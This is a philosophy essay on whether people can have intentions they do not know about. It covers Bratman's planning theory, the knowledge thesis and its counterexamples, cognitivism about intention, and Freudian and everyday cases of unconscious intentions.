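If the player doesn't intend to hit target 1, we still need to explain what directs his left hand towards it. In his 1987 book, Bratman explained it by a guiding desire, a desire that steers action towards a goal without being an intention to reach it. The player's representation of hitting the target guides what he does, but he isn't settled on hitting it. Hitting target 1 is one of his goals, and so is hitting target 2.

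The idea of a guiding desire makes it easier to see how someone could have a goal without knowing it, but harder to show that she has an intention she does not know about. If a guiding desire explains why the woman takes her books home, she is right to say that she has made no decision, but she would be wrong to say that taking them home had nothing to do with leaving.

Like Setiya, Bratman thinks that people can bring about a foreseen side effect intentionally without intending it. He imagines running a marathon in heirloom sneakers, knowing that the race will wear them down. If he notices this as he runs, he may well be wearing them down intentionally. But he isn't looking for ways to wear them down, and he doesn't check their condition to see whether he is succeeding. By contrast, if he intends to be at the track by nine, he will work out how to get there and watch the time.

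This is a useful test for claims about what people secretly intend. Suppose a man knows that his late nights at the office are ruining his marriage, and a friend concludes that he intends to ruin it. The friend would have better evidence if the man found some other reason to stay away whenever work was quiet, or started an argument each time things at home improved. Even then, he might have a guiding desire to end the marriage rather than an intention.

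Hugh McCann objected in 1991 that this approach multiplies states that resemble intentions. It distinguishes intentions to do something, intentions to try to do it, and guiding desires to do it. It also makes ordinary phrases ambiguous. For Bratman, it must be true in one sense and false in another that the player moves his left hand "with the intention of" hitting target 1. A theory of intention ought to explain what Anscombe's three forms have in common, and it does this less well if the intention with which someone acts is sometimes not an intention.

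Setiya describes several ways to avoid the extra states. One is to treat guiding desires as intentions and say that consistency is only a general requirement, which a good chance of a reward can outweigh. Another is to allow partial intentions, like partial beliefs, so that the player partly intends to hit each target.

Núñez describes a third position. Some philosophers hold that being settled on pursuing a goal just is intending it, so the player intends to hit each target and isn't irrational. Núñez shows that they can still accept a weaker norm of consistency. It forbids someone who intends one end from intending another if she believes that *intending* the second would prevent her from achieving the first. The player doesn't break this norm, because he thinks he may well miss. If target 1 were so easy that he would be sure to hit it once he intended to, that intention would sabotage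 his attempt on target 2. Núñez claims only that the video games are no objection to this norm, not that it is correct.

McCann's complaint has some force as a point about the word "intention", but a scientist who has applied for two grants still differs from one who is already hiring for a project. Whatever we call their states of mind, only the second is making other decisions on the assumption that the project will go ahead. Someone looking for unknown intentions needs to know which of these two states of mind they have found.

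### Which roles could an intention play unnoticed?

The people in Bratman's examples know what they plan to do. If someone had asked him about Sunday, he could have said that he was flying home. But none of the four roles includes knowing that one has the intention. The theory therefore allows for unknown intentions, though Bratman does not say so when he sets it out. Whether such intentions are possible depends on whether a state could play these roles unnoticed.

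An intention could easily resist reconsideration without anyone noticing. The woman with the books might never raise the question of whether to stay. Her intention to leave might be especially stable if she didn't know she had it, because she couldn't decide to review it. She might still drop it if her circumstances changed, since the habits that prompt people to think again mostly work without deliberation. But she would have to think about leaving to reconsider it in the full sense, by asking herself whether it was still a good idea.

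Much control of action also happens outside awareness. In *Conscious Intentions*, Elisabeth Pacherie describes an experiment by Pisella and colleagues (2000), who told people reaching for a target to stop if it moved. For about 200 milliseconds, their hands followed the target anyway. In a second experiment, participants had to point at a green target beside a red one, and the two targets sometimes swapped colours as the participants began to move. Those told to stop made no automatic corrections this time, and those told to follow the green target took significantly longer to complete the movement. Pacherie takes this as evidence that people correct for a change of position automatically, but need intentional control to correct for a change of colour.

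These results concern small adjustments to a movement. The participants knew that they were reaching for a target, and why. A state has to connect actions spread over many weeks if it is to control conduct as an intention to leave a job would. The woman knows that she is carrying books home and letting her subscriptions lapse, but she may not know that a single goal explains both. A goal could plausibly connect these actions without her noticing, but a guiding desire could do so as well as an intention.

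It is harder to see how someone could plan the means to an end without thinking of the end. Bratman could hardly compare the cab with the bus without thinking about getting to the airport. Similarly, the woman must be thinking about leaving if she works out how much notice she has to give. But she may tell herself that she is only curious, or that it is sensible to know her rights. People think through many possibilities they don't intend to pursue. So this kind of reasoning seems to require her to be aware of the end, but not to be aware that she is settled on it.

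An intention could rule out options in a similar way. She might turn down every long project at work because each one strikes her as dull. We could test whether she intends to leave or only wishes to by offering her a project she would find fascinating. If she only wishes to leave, we would expect her to be tempted, and perhaps to accept. If leaving is settled, she may dismiss the project without really considering it, as Bratman dismissed the limousine.

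But incompatible plans sometimes get past the filter. Bratman says that when an agent *notices* that her intentions are inconsistent, she will generally try to revise them. Suppose the woman agrees to run a committee for the next three years. If she knew she intended to leave, she would see the conflict and withdraw, but if she doesn't know, she may stay on the committee and keep taking her books home.

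This makes unknown intentions hard to establish on the planning theory. We would expect an intention that someone doesn't know about to leave conflicts like this one unresolved. But a goal that coexists with a conflicting plan looks more like a guiding desire than an intention, as the player's goals do. If someone pointed out the conflict to her and she immediately resigned from the committee, she might have been settled on leaving all along, or the conversation might have made her decide. If she found that there was nothing left to decide, she had probably settled the matter already.

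### What are conscious intentions for?

Pacherie thinks the main use of conscious intentions may be in acting with other people. Someone acting alone can often rely on automatic corrections, but two people carrying out a task together also have to maintain a shared understanding of what they are doing. They may be unsure whether they want the same thing, who should do what, or what each of them already knows.

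Some coordination needs no awareness of one's own intentions. For example, people can fall into the same rhythm without meaning to. But this doesn't help when they have to do different things, and it can get in the way. In Steve Reich's *Drumming*, musicians have to play the same pattern out of step, so they have to resist the pull towards playing it together.

When automatic coordination isn't enough, people talk or use gestures. Pacherie describes a study in which the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues filmed two people assembling a television stand. One would propose where a piece should go, and the other would agree, object or suggest a change. They worked out most of the plan as they went along. Pacherie argues that people must be aware of their intentions to communicate them deliberately. Bratman similarly includes common knowledge among several conditions that he thinks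 are together enough for people to share an intention, although he leaves open that they might share one in some other way.

For such exchanges to be useful, what people say about their intentions must also give others some reason to expect them to act accordingly. Bratman agrees that intentions normally support such expectations but, like Núñez, doesn't think that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. Bratman might plan to stop at a bookstore on his way home while knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bicycle and may ride straight past. He can still tell a friend that he plans to stop, but he would be wise to add that he may forget.

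Pacherie calls her account of how conscious intentions arose a "creation myth" to acknowledge that it is speculative. Her point about communication doesn't depend on that history, and it explains well why it helps people to know what they intend. But it doesn't show that people can't have intentions without knowing what they are. Pacherie herself believes people have motor intentions whose content they may be unable to bring to consciousness.

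Other people can even make plans around an intention its owner doesn't know about. The woman's colleagues may already be discussing who will take over her projects. They can't find out from her when she means to go, though, because she would sincerely say she hasn't decided to leave.

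## Must an agent know what it is doing to do it intentionally?

If the woman who takes her books home is leaving intentionally, Anscombe would expect her to know that she is leaving. According to the general principle, which philosophers call the knowledge thesis, someone is doing something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it.

The thesis that an agent must know what it is doing to do it intentionally applies to an action under a particular description. Anscombe's example of a man who knows he is sawing a plank, but not that the plank is Smith's, is consistent with the thesis because he isn't intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

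### The case for the knowledge thesis

Suppose you sit on your phone and it dials a friend's number. You are calling your friend, but not intentionally, and the obvious explanation is that you don't know you are doing it. If your friend asked why you were calling, you would say you weren't aware that you were. On Anscombe's test, that answer means the question doesn't apply.

Russell, in *Acting as a Reason*, uses this example to show that the agent also needs the right kind of knowledge. If you hear the phone ringing and realise what has happened, you know that you are calling someone, but the call still isn't intentional. It wouldn't become intentional even if, by coincidence, you had just decided to call the same friend and were reaching for the phone. A call is intentional only if it happens because of what the caller knows. Anscombe described practical knowledge as "the cause of what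 it understands", by which she meant that the action would not be the kind of action it is without this knowledge, not that the knowledge triggers the action.

Anscombe also held that agents have this knowledge without observation. *Alienation or Regress* (Piñeros Glasscock 2020) gives the example of someone raising three fingers, who doesn't normally have to look at her hand to find out how many she is raising. Anscombe accepted that practical knowledge often rests partly on what the agent sees and feels, but thought it goes beyond what observation or earlier evidence could support.

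Another argument for the thesis is that acting for a reason involves knowing why one is acting, and that this distinguishes it from the goal-directed behaviour of other animals. When Maria buys flour to bake a cake, she knows why she is buying it, and she couldn't know this without knowing that she is buying it. The argument works less well for the reviewer who writes a harsh report out of envy. He knows that he is writing a harsh report but is wrong about why, so something other than knowing the explanation must account for his knowledge of what he is doing.

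The knowledge need not be conscious, as Setiya stresses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A driver who is thinking about dinner can know that she is driving home. The thesis would be much less plausible if it required people to attend to everything they do intentionally.

### Building belief into intention

If people know what they are doing intentionally, they presumably also believe that they are doing it. Cognitivists about intention go further and say that this belief is at least part of the intention. On their view, intending to bake on Saturday consists at least partly in believing that one will.

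Many philosophers who take nothing else from Anscombe accept some version of this. Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it". This would make sense if an intention includes a belief that one will act. But the remark may also be odd because people usually announce an intention so that others can rely on it.

Intending must involve more than belief, since Maria may believe that she is about to sneeze without intending to. Adding a desire isn't enough, because the belief and the desire might be unrelated. And if the desire alone moved her to act, the belief would merely reflect what she was going to do anyway. Setiya and the American philosopher David Velleman both try to give the belief a part in producing the action.

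Velleman originally proposed that an intention is an expectation that makes itself come true. Maria expects to bake on Saturday because she wants this expectation to be fulfilled, and she understands that it is an expectation of this kind. She also has a general desire to know what she is doing, which gives her a motive to do what she expects to do. (Velleman later replaced this desire with an aim that belongs to her psychological machinery and not to her as a person.) Bratman objected that the proposal applies to too many beliefs. If people are generally moved to confirm their expectations about themselves, someone who expects to trip over a step would be moved to do so.

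Setiya adapts an idea of Gilbert Harman's to avoid this problem. He says that only some beliefs about one's own actions can guide and motivate those actions through practical thought. Maria's belief that she will bake can lead her to buy flour in order to bake, while her belief that she will trip does not lead her to look for a step to trip on. This account fits the examples better than Velleman's, but explains less about where the belief gets its power to motivate.

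If cognitivism is true, it explains what Anscombe's three forms of intention have in common. On this view, an intention for the future involves a belief about what one is going to do, intentional action involves a belief about what one is doing, and the intention with which one acts involves a belief about why one is doing it.

Cognitivism may also explain the norms of planning. If Maria intended to spend Saturday morning both at home and at the seaside, she would have inconsistent beliefs, which are irrational whether or not inconsistent plans are irrational in themselves. Means-end coherence is harder to explain. If Helen intends to paint her fence, then according to cognitivism she believes that she will, and since she also believes that she has to buy paint, she should conclude that she will buy some. But Bratman points out that she could merely predict that she will buy paint, without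 intending to. Her beliefs would then be coherent, but she would still lack an intention to take the means to her end.

Cognitivism implies that the woman with the books doesn't intend to leave unless she believes that she will. It therefore rules out secret intentions in people who have no such belief, conscious or unconscious. But it doesn't imply that people always know what they intend. Believing that one will leave is different from believing that one intends to leave, and a cognitivist can allow that the first belief is unconscious.

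### Ten carbon copies

Davidson's best-known objection to the knowledge thesis is the example of a man who writes heavily on a stack of paper with carbon sheets in between. He wants to make ten legible copies, but he doesn't know whether the impression is reaching the bottom of the stack and isn't at all confident that it is. Davidson held that if the man is making ten copies, he is making them intentionally. If Davidson is right, the example also counts against cognitivism, since the man doesn't even believe that he is making ten copies.

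Harman and Velleman reply that he only intends to *try* to make ten copies, and he knows that he is trying. But if that were all he intended, he would have done everything he intended even if the last three sheets were blank. Unlike the player of Bratman's linked video games, he has no special reason not to intend to succeed. People may also doubt that they will even try. A forgetful man who intends to post his bills on the way to work may suspect that he will walk past the postbox.

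Michael Thompson and Will Small defend Anscombe in a different way. According to Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, they distinguish two versions of the story. In the ordinary version, the man checks the stack after writing. If only seven copies have come out, he removes them and writes again on the remaining sheets. He is making ten copies throughout, just as you can be driving to a friend's house while taking a wrong turning. He can know that he is making ten copies without knowing that the first attempt will be enough. If it isn't, he learns that he hasn't finished yet, not that he has failed.

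In the other version, he has only one attempt. Thompson and Small agree that in that case he doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he is making them intentionally. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins.

Kirley accepts what they say about the ordinary version but rejects the comparison with the lottery. The man has an ability to make ten copies at once, which he could use again in similar circumstances, whereas a lottery winner has no such ability to win. Kirley uses two examples to show that being unsure of success is different from succeeding by luck. Suppose you name a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up. You can be fairly confident of winning, but if you do, you don't win intentionally. But a dancer who has mastered a difficult move may be convinced that she will get it wrong on stage, and if she gets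 it right, she still does so intentionally.

This seems to answer Thompson and Small. But the dancer has another kind of knowledge, since she knows *how* to perform the move even when she doubts that she will. Kirley thinks that both sides have been looking for the wrong kind of knowledge, and that this know-how makes the dancer's success intentional. People can know how to do something without knowing that they know how.

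### A numb hand

Setiya describes a patient who is recovering from paralysis and doesn't know whether he can clench his fist yet. His hand is behind his back and under anaesthetic, so he can't see or feel it. He tries to clench it, and it closes. He seems to have clenched it intentionally, although he may not believe that he has.

The patient's aim was surely to close his hand, which counts against the reply that he only intended to try. The reply that he knew that clenching his fist was in progress is less convincing here than it was for the man who could check his copies and start again. If the patient's hand had not moved at all, it is hard to see what would have been in progress. Anscombe herself called it a "false avenue of escape" to say that people really do, in the intentional sense, whatever they think they are doing.

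Setiya's own answer is that confidence comes in degrees. Before the patient decides to clench his fist, he has no reason to think it is closing, but once he decides, he might think there is an even chance that it is. Setiya suggests that forming an intention makes people more confident than they would otherwise be that they are acting or will act. This account also fits the forgetful man, who is more likely to post his bills if he intends to than if he doesn't.

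This answer keeps a connection between intention and belief, but it doesn't defend the knowledge thesis, because a patient who thinks his fist is as likely as not to be closing doesn't know that it is. Some cognitivists therefore describe the will as a *capacity* to know what one is doing, which circumstances can impede. Eyesight is a way of knowing about the world even though fog can stop people from seeing. Similarly, the patient's anaesthetic may stop him from knowing about an action that he would normally know about. This position is reasonable, but it implies that someone can act intentionally without knowing what she is doing.

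### The batter

In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter (2022) describe a great baseball player who intends to hit a home run, believes that he is hitting one, swings with superb control, and succeeds. They think he hits the home run intentionally but doesn't know that he is hitting one.

Shepherd and Carter use base hits as their example because an opponent might say that home runs are too rare to be intentional. Mark McGwire hit home runs more often than anyone else with a long career, but only about once in every eleven times at bat. For a base hit, the batter only has to hit the ball so that he can run safely to first base. Albert Pujols did this 212 times in 2003, in about 36% of his official attempts. It would be strange to attribute all of those hits to luck, but a belief that comes true about a third of the time isn't knowledge.

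They explain that you don't know something if you could easily have been wrong about it, but you can do something intentionally even if you could easily have failed, provided your success comes from your control over what you are doing. This applies to everyday actions as well as athletic ones. In one of their examples, Beth tries to crack eggs without letting any run down the side of the bowl. She often fails, but when she succeeds, she does it intentionally.

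The reply that the batter only intends to try is weak, because people can surely intend to do what they often succeed in doing. The reply that the hit is already in progress also has a problem. If a batter can know that he is getting a hit however slim his chances are, then the man with one attempt at making ten carbon copies should also know that he is making them, and Thompson has no reason to compare him to someone with a lottery ticket.

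The reply about degrees of confidence depends on the details of the example. In Shepherd and Carter's version, the batter fully believes that he is getting a hit, so he is a counterexample to the knowledge thesis but not to cognitivism. But a batter who thought about his own record would be unlikely to believe this, though he might well be more confident of getting a hit than if he hadn't meant to hit the ball.

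John Schwenkler, who wrote a guide to Anscombe's *Intention*, accepts that the knowledge thesis has exceptions but considers them decidedly unusual. The example of Beth's eggs suggests that they are fairly common.

Piñeros Glasscock argues against the thesis without relying on examples of luck. In the version that Shepherd and Carter discuss, Sisyphus is mopping a floor with water that gradually gets dirtier. At first he is cleaning the floor and knows it, but by the end he is only moving dirt around. Suppose that whenever he is intentionally cleaning, he knows that he is. If he knows it at one moment, he must still be cleaning an instant later, since otherwise he could too easily have been wrong. But then he must know it at that later moment too, so he must still be cleaning an instant after that. Repeating this step implies that he is still cleaning at the end, when he obviously isn't.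 So at some point he must have been intentionally cleaning without knowing it. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese think that a revised version of the thesis can survive this argument. Even if it can't, the argument only shows that people can be ignorant of what they are doing in borderline cases.

### What non-philosophers say

Philosophers' theories might influence their judgements about such cases, so Romy Vekony, Alfred Mele and David Rose put some simpler cases to ordinary people. *Intentional action without knowledge* (2020) reports two studies, each with 250 adults in the United States. Each participant read one of five stories and rated three statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements said that the person in the story knew he or she was doing something, was aware of doing it, and did it intentionally.

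The first study was about skilled actions. In one story, Andy, who makes 92% of his free throws in basketball, is practising in a gym. Lightning cuts off the power just as the ball leaves his hands, and thunder drowns out the sound, so he can't see or hear that the ball goes in. The second study was about habits. Suzy locks her front door on her way to work, but she is so preoccupied that she is "completely unaware" of doing so, and she later walks back from her car to check.

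| Mean rating | Intentional | Knew | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: skilled actions | 5.06 | 2.38 | 2.20 |
| Study 2: habitual actions | 4.88 | 3.32 | 3.05 |

On average, participants agreed that the actions were intentional and disagreed that the agents knew or were aware of what they were doing. The result was less clear in the story where Andy was playing mini-golf, as the average rating for "intentionally" was 4.40, not reliably above the midpoint of 4. In the second study, quite a few participants didn't accept that Suzy was unaware of what she was doing. When Vekony and colleagues excluded everyone who had rated knowledge or awareness at 4 or more, the average for "intentionally" fell to 4.38, still reliably above the midpoint.

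Vekony and colleagues don't claim that this refutes the knowledge thesis. They argue that philosophers who discuss intentional action usually want to explain a concept that everyone uses, and if their theory departs too far from ordinary judgements, they may be describing a different concept. This gives some reason to doubt the thesis, but Anscombe could reply that she was describing the actions to which her question "Why?" applies, whether or not other people would call exactly those actions intentional.

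The stories can also be interpreted in other ways. Andy can see and hear normally until the ball leaves his hands, so he presumably knows that he is shooting at the basket. He just doesn't find out whether the ball went in, and Thompson would say that practical knowledge doesn't cover that. Suzy's story is a better test, because her door is locked as soon as she has turned the key. But participants are simply told that she was unaware. In real life, someone who can't remember locking her door may have known what she was doing and forgotten it a minute later.

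The participants also weren't asked what Andy and Suzy intended or believed. If people can do things intentionally without intending to do them, as Bratman and Setiya hold, these ratings don't show whether the participants thought that Suzy intended to lock the door.

Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, tries to accommodate both Anscombe and her critics. He agrees that a distracted driver gets home intentionally without knowledge she could put into words. But he thinks the driver has another sort of knowledge, which consists in an ability to act for her reasons. His example is a cyclist who says that you start a right turn by steering right. In fact you usually start by steering left, and the cyclist does this too. His riding shows knowledge that is missing from his account of it, whereas a novice at darts who hits the bullseye once and then misses every time doesn't show such knowledge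 in that throw.

The cyclist does know that he is turning right, though he is mistaken about how he does it. But if Kearl is right that intentional action requires only this practical sort of knowledge, the requirement would still allow people to have purposes they can't report.

### Licensed wishful thinking

Grice raised a different objection, about what could entitle people to believe that they will do what they intend. Suppose Maria rarely bakes, so on Monday morning there is little evidence that she will bake on Saturday. Then she decides to bake that day to please her neighbour. If her intention includes a belief that she will bake, she has come to believe something because she wants it to be true. Grice said that this would make decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking".

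Velleman and Harman reply that Maria doesn't need evidence beforehand that she will bake. She knows that if she forms the belief, it will come true, and that she will then have good evidence for it, because she generally does what she intends. Critics say that this makes an intention look like an act of faith. Someone might have no evidence that he can leap across a chasm, but know that he would succeed if he believed he could. It isn't clear that he could rationally form that belief, or that Maria's decision to bake is like this.

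Setiya answers that Maria is entitled to the belief because she knows how to bake. Kearl and Carter similarly argue in *Easy Practical Knowledge* that a skill gives people some justification for beliefs about what they are doing. Their example is a locksmith who wrongly doubts that she can pick a certain lock. Her skill gives her some justification for believing that her method will work, although her doubts may prevent her from knowing that it will.

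Russell has two objections to Setiya's answer. The first is that people can sensibly intend to do things they don't yet know how to do, such as dancing the tango at their wedding. The second is harder to answer. Maria knows how to knit a scarf as well as bake a cake, and she might have given her neighbour either. Her know-how can't explain why she should believe that she will bake rather than knit. Only her preference explains that, so Grice's worry remains.

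### Inferring what one is doing

Sarah Paul, an American philosopher of action, avoids the problem by denying that intentions include beliefs about what one will do. On her view, people infer what they are doing from what they intend. Piñeros Glasscock sets out the inference for someone who is going to take a walk:

- I intend to take a walk after lunch.
- If I intend to take a walk after lunch, I will take one.
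- So I will take a walk after lunch.

She knows the first premise because people have privileged access to their own intentions. Her evidence for the second may include her abilities, her circumstances and her record of doing what she intends. Paul thinks that people usually make such inferences so quickly and automatically that they don't notice, which explains why they seem to know directly what they are doing.

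Paul's account can easily explain the case of the man making carbon copies. He knows that he intends to make ten, but he has no good evidence that he will succeed, so he can't infer that he is making ten. Setiya objects that people can always fail to draw an inference, so on Paul's account someone could do something intentionally without believing that she was doing it. Paul welcomes this result, since she doesn't think intentional action requires such a belief. Russell finds the account disappointing because it gives up so much of Anscombe's picture. On Paul's account, an agent's knowledge of what she is doing is no longer necessary for intentional action, it rests on evidence, and the action doesn't happen because of it.

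Piñeros Glasscock argues that Paul's account alienates people from their own actions. Someone who sees a fire in the fireplace can predict that the room will warm up, and it will do so without her help. But a walk she intends to take won't happen unless she takes it. If her only reason for believing that she will walk is that she usually does what she intends, she is treating her walk like the warming of the room.

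He illustrates this with Moria, who writes down her plans because she often forgets them. She treats her notes as irrevocable commands, and wouldn't skip the gym for a million dollars once she had written that she would go. When someone asks what she is doing that day, she checks her diary and predicts that she will do what it says. She may well be right, and the notes record her own intentions, but she knows what she will do as a spectator might. Most people who check a diary are only reminding themselves of a plan they still regard as theirs to keep or drop.

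Paul could say instead that the walker accepts the second premise because she knows she will carry out her intention. But if carrying out the intention is the same as taking the walk, she has assumed what she was trying to infer. If it is a separate intentional action, she needs another inference to know she will perform it, and the same problem repeats without end.

The example of Maria makes the argument about alienation look more conclusive than it is. Maria could expect to bake because she usually keeps to her plans, and still think the choice was up to her. Paul suggested to Piñeros Glasscock that an agent might assume she won't change her mind. He replied that someone who is deciding what to do can't treat her intention as settling this, because she is able to change it. That is true, but she can still have good evidence that she won't. Piñeros Glasscock seems right that people rarely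 think about their plans this way, and that it would be unsettling if they always did.

### Knowing one's action and knowing one's intention

Paul's inference starts from knowledge of what one intends. She has argued elsewhere that people can get this knowledge by making a decision. Peter Carruthers, among others, thinks they have to interpret themselves much as they interpret other people. On either view, knowing what one intends is different from knowing what one is doing.

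The man with the carbon paper doesn't know that he is making ten copies, but he knows that he is trying to make ten. The patient likewise knows that he means to clench his fist, and the batter knows that he means to get a hit. All three are unsure only of their success. Even Suzy, if someone had stopped her on the way to her car, would probably have said that she meant to lock the door. So these cases may refute the knowledge thesis, but they aren't examples of people who don't know what they intend.

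The woman with the books is in the opposite position, because she knows what she is carrying but may not know that she is settled on leaving. If she doesn't know this, she lacks the premise she would need, on Paul's account, to infer that she is leaving. To find out, she would have to notice how empty her shelves have become, as her colleagues did.

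## Can an intention operate without awareness?

If the woman who takes her books home is settled on leaving without knowing it, an intention she isn't aware of is shaping what she does.

People can be unaware of an intention in two ways. Maria isn't thinking about her plan to bake a cake while she fills in her tax return, but she would mention it at once if a friend asked about her weekend. Sigmund Freud called such ideas preconscious. He kept the word "unconscious" for ideas that a person can't bring to mind because something in her resists them, and he called this resistance repression. It is easy to accept that intentions are often preconscious. The disputed cases are intentions that the agent can't bring to mind, and intentions that guide an action while the agent isn't aware of them.

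### Slips of the tongue

Some of Freud's best-known evidence came from slips of the tongue. In one of his examples, the president of a parliament opened a sitting by declaring it closed. He noticed only when the members laughed, and then corrected himself. *Intentionality and (Un)Consciousness* concludes that the president said the words with an unconscious intention, since his behaviour rules out a conscious one.

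This doesn't follow, because he may not have intended to say "closed" at all. "Open" and "closed" are opposites, and a president regularly uses both in very similar sentences, so they would be easy to swap. Freud made a much stronger claim, quoted in Reason's (2000) *Freudian slips revisited*, that a slip of the tongue can't occur unless the speaker has suppressed an earlier intention to say something. Reason describes the conflict behind a slip as one between a need or wish and the desire to keep it hidden. But a wish is less than an intention, and the president may have longed for the sitting to be over without being settled on ending it. If he had been settled on it, we would expect him to look for another way to send the members home after they laughed at his first attempt.

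Freud's readers disagree about which of these he meant. O'Reilly, in *Unconscious intentions in Freud's theory of mind*, argues that Freud thought people intend their slips. On this reading, a slip comes from purposeful mental processes that the speaker could in principle become aware of, without a prior hidden act of deciding to make it. O'Reilly was arguing against Gregory Boudreaux, who thought Freud meant only that the organism automatically discharges a repressed wish, much as a startled person drops what she is holding.

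O'Reilly replies that slips resemble many actions that result from unconscious desires, and that we regard those actions as intended. This seems the weakest part of his case. A host who secretly wants his guests to leave may keep glancing at the clock. His desire explains the glances, but it doesn't establish that he intends to hurry anyone out. Likewise, an unconscious desire could explain a slip without the slip being intended.

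Lumer (2019), in *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, starts from the common view that an action is behaviour caused by an intention that represents it beforehand. A Freudian slip might meet this condition with unconscious states in place of conscious ones. Lumer finds it debatable whether the slip would then be an action, but he denies that it would be one in the full sense, because the person's conscious self wouldn't control it.

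### Is the idea incoherent?

In 1967 the philosopher Frederick Siegler argued that Freud's notion of an unconscious intention is incoherent. If he was right, nothing a patient says or does could be evidence for one.

Hamlyn (1971), in *Unconscious Intentions*, asked more generally whether someone can do a thing intentionally while unconscious of doing it. He noted that many philosophers would say no because they accept the knowledge thesis. That thesis suggests a short argument for Siegler's conclusion: people who act on an intention know what they are doing, people who are unconscious of what they are doing don't know it, and so nobody can act on an intention unconsciously.

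Both premises are doubtful. One is the knowledge thesis, which the cases of the batter and the numb hand call into question. The other is doubtful because people know many things without thinking about them, as a driver knows that she is driving home while she plans dinner. Even if the argument worked, it would apply only to people who have already begun to act. It wouldn't apply to someone who intends to build a squirrel house one day, because he hasn't yet begun an action for him to know about.

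Hamlyn defended unconscious intentions without relying on Freud's theory. According to Gustafson's *On Unconscious Intentions* (1973), if this defence succeeded, arguments like Siegler's would fail to show that the notion is incoherent, and one could use Hamlyn's ordinary cases to reconstruct Freud's notion.

The point about incoherence is sound, since one genuine example of an unconscious intention shows that there can be such a thing. But the reconstruction would need more than ordinary cases. Suppose someone locks the back door while talking on the phone, and Hamlyn is right that she does so intentionally and unconsciously. She would still recognise her intention as soon as anyone asked about it. Freud's patients would sincerely deny their intentions, and he thought something in them was keeping those intentions from awareness. The phone example doesn't help show that an intention could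 persist under those conditions.

One can also reject unconscious intentions without calling them incoherent. Steele (1974), in *Unconscious intentions*, argued that there are no good reasons to suppose they exist. This is harder to refute than Siegler's claim, because an opponent has to produce a case that a wish, a habit or a mistake would not explain equally well.

### A quarrel between friends

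David Velleman describes a case that looks more promising than a slip. A man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, he answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Thinking about it later, he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution made his replies so hurtful.

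Velleman asked whether the man himself had made this decision. His desires caused the resolution, which caused his behaviour, but he may feel that this happened in him without his taking part. Velleman concluded that the usual account of action, on which desires cause intentions and intentions cause actions, leaves something out. But Velleman's description assumes that there was a resolution, and the evening might have gone in exactly the same way if the man had only been nursing his grievances.

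To tell whether the man had resolved to end the friendship or only had grievances, we would have to know what he would have done if the evening had gone differently. If he only had grievances, an apology from his friend over the first drink would probably have softened him. If he had resolved to end the friendship, he might have felt oddly disappointed by the apology and found something else to quarrel about. His other plans would also be evidence. Having just booked a holiday for the two of them would count against a resolution, while leaving his friend off his birthday guest list without asking himself why would count in favour of one.

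The man's later realisation is weaker evidence. He is remembering those weeks knowing how the evening ended, and he may find it easier to think that he had decided to end the friendship than that he lost it by being rude.

The meeting itself also counts against a resolution to end the friendship. He arranged it to make peace, so if he had also resolved to break with his friend, he had two intentions that couldn't both succeed. He may not have noticed the conflict, but on the planning theory that resolution should have stopped him from setting up a reconciliation. Velleman's story therefore gives us good reason to believe in a motive that caused the quarrel, or perhaps a guiding desire to end the friendship, but not yet in an intention to end it.

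Lumer's account gives another reason for doubt. He thinks an intention is a belief that one option is the best of those considered. To decide well, a person has to find the options, work out the possible results of each and their likelihood, evaluate those results, and combine all of this into one judgement. Lumer argues that unconscious processes can do this correctly only in simple cases, because they specialise in narrow tasks and tend to follow associations instead of logic. Whether to end a long friendship is not a simple question, so an unconscious decision about it would probably be a bad one. But people also make bad decisions consciously, so this does not show that the decision could not be made unconsciously.

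If the man did have a resolution, we can at least explain why he didn't know about it. Vierkant (2015), in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?*, discusses Richard Moran's account of self-knowledge, on which people normally come to know what they intend by considering what to do and settling the question, rather than by looking for evidence about themselves. For example, a gambling addict may know from experience that she is likely to gamble tonight, but if she thinks it over and decides not to, she intends not to gamble. The man in Velleman's story never considered whether to end the friendship. If his grievances turned into an intention anyway, it formed without the deliberation through which people usually learn what they intend, and he would have to learn about it from his behaviour.

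### Routine actions

Other arguments for unconscious intentions appeal to everyday actions. Davidson's example was a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. She may have done this so often that she does it while thinking about something else. According to Schlosser's *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, philosophers who regard intentions as distinct states of mind, including Alfred Mele, hold that the cook acts intentionally if an intention starts and guides what she does. On their view, she need not be aware of the intention at the time, as long as she could become aware of it.

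This is plausible because the cook's movements respond to her purpose. She adds more if the stew is bland and reaches for a different jar if the first is empty. Most everyday behaviour seems to be habitual, so if intentional action required a conscious intention, people would do very little intentionally.

Mele's view depends heavily on what the cook would say if someone asked. Her answer would normally be right, but it doesn't prove that she had the intention before she was asked. Like Paul's explanation of his umbrella, it might only be a sensible reason for doing that sort of thing. What she does when the jar is empty is better evidence that she already had the intention.

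Mele's cases have the same limitation as the case of the woman locking her back door. They are good examples of people acting on an intention without thinking about it, but those people could easily say what they intend.

### Bayne's argument against unconscious volition

Many philosophers think that beliefs, desires and intentions can be either conscious or unconscious. Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, calls this the gonochoric view of the mind, after the biological term for species in which every individual is either male or female. He thinks this view is wrong about at least one kind of mental state, which he calls a volition.

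Unlike an intention, which can last for months, a volition exists only while it is starting and guiding an action. Maria has a volition to crack an egg only when she is cracking it. Bayne thinks that an intention can affect what happens only by producing volitions, and that volitions are always conscious. He doesn't deny that intentions can be unconscious, and he mentions an argument that lasting states of this kind can never be conscious at all.

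He begins with a neurological disorder, anarchic hand syndrome, in which one of a patient's hands pursues goals that she doesn't share. It may grasp a doorknob, lift a cup of tea to her lips when she knows it is too hot, or seize the steering wheel while she is driving. Patients say that the hand "has a mind of its own" and use the other hand to hold it back. Something in the patient's brain represents a goal and directs the hand towards it. If that were enough for a volition, these patients would have unconscious volitions.

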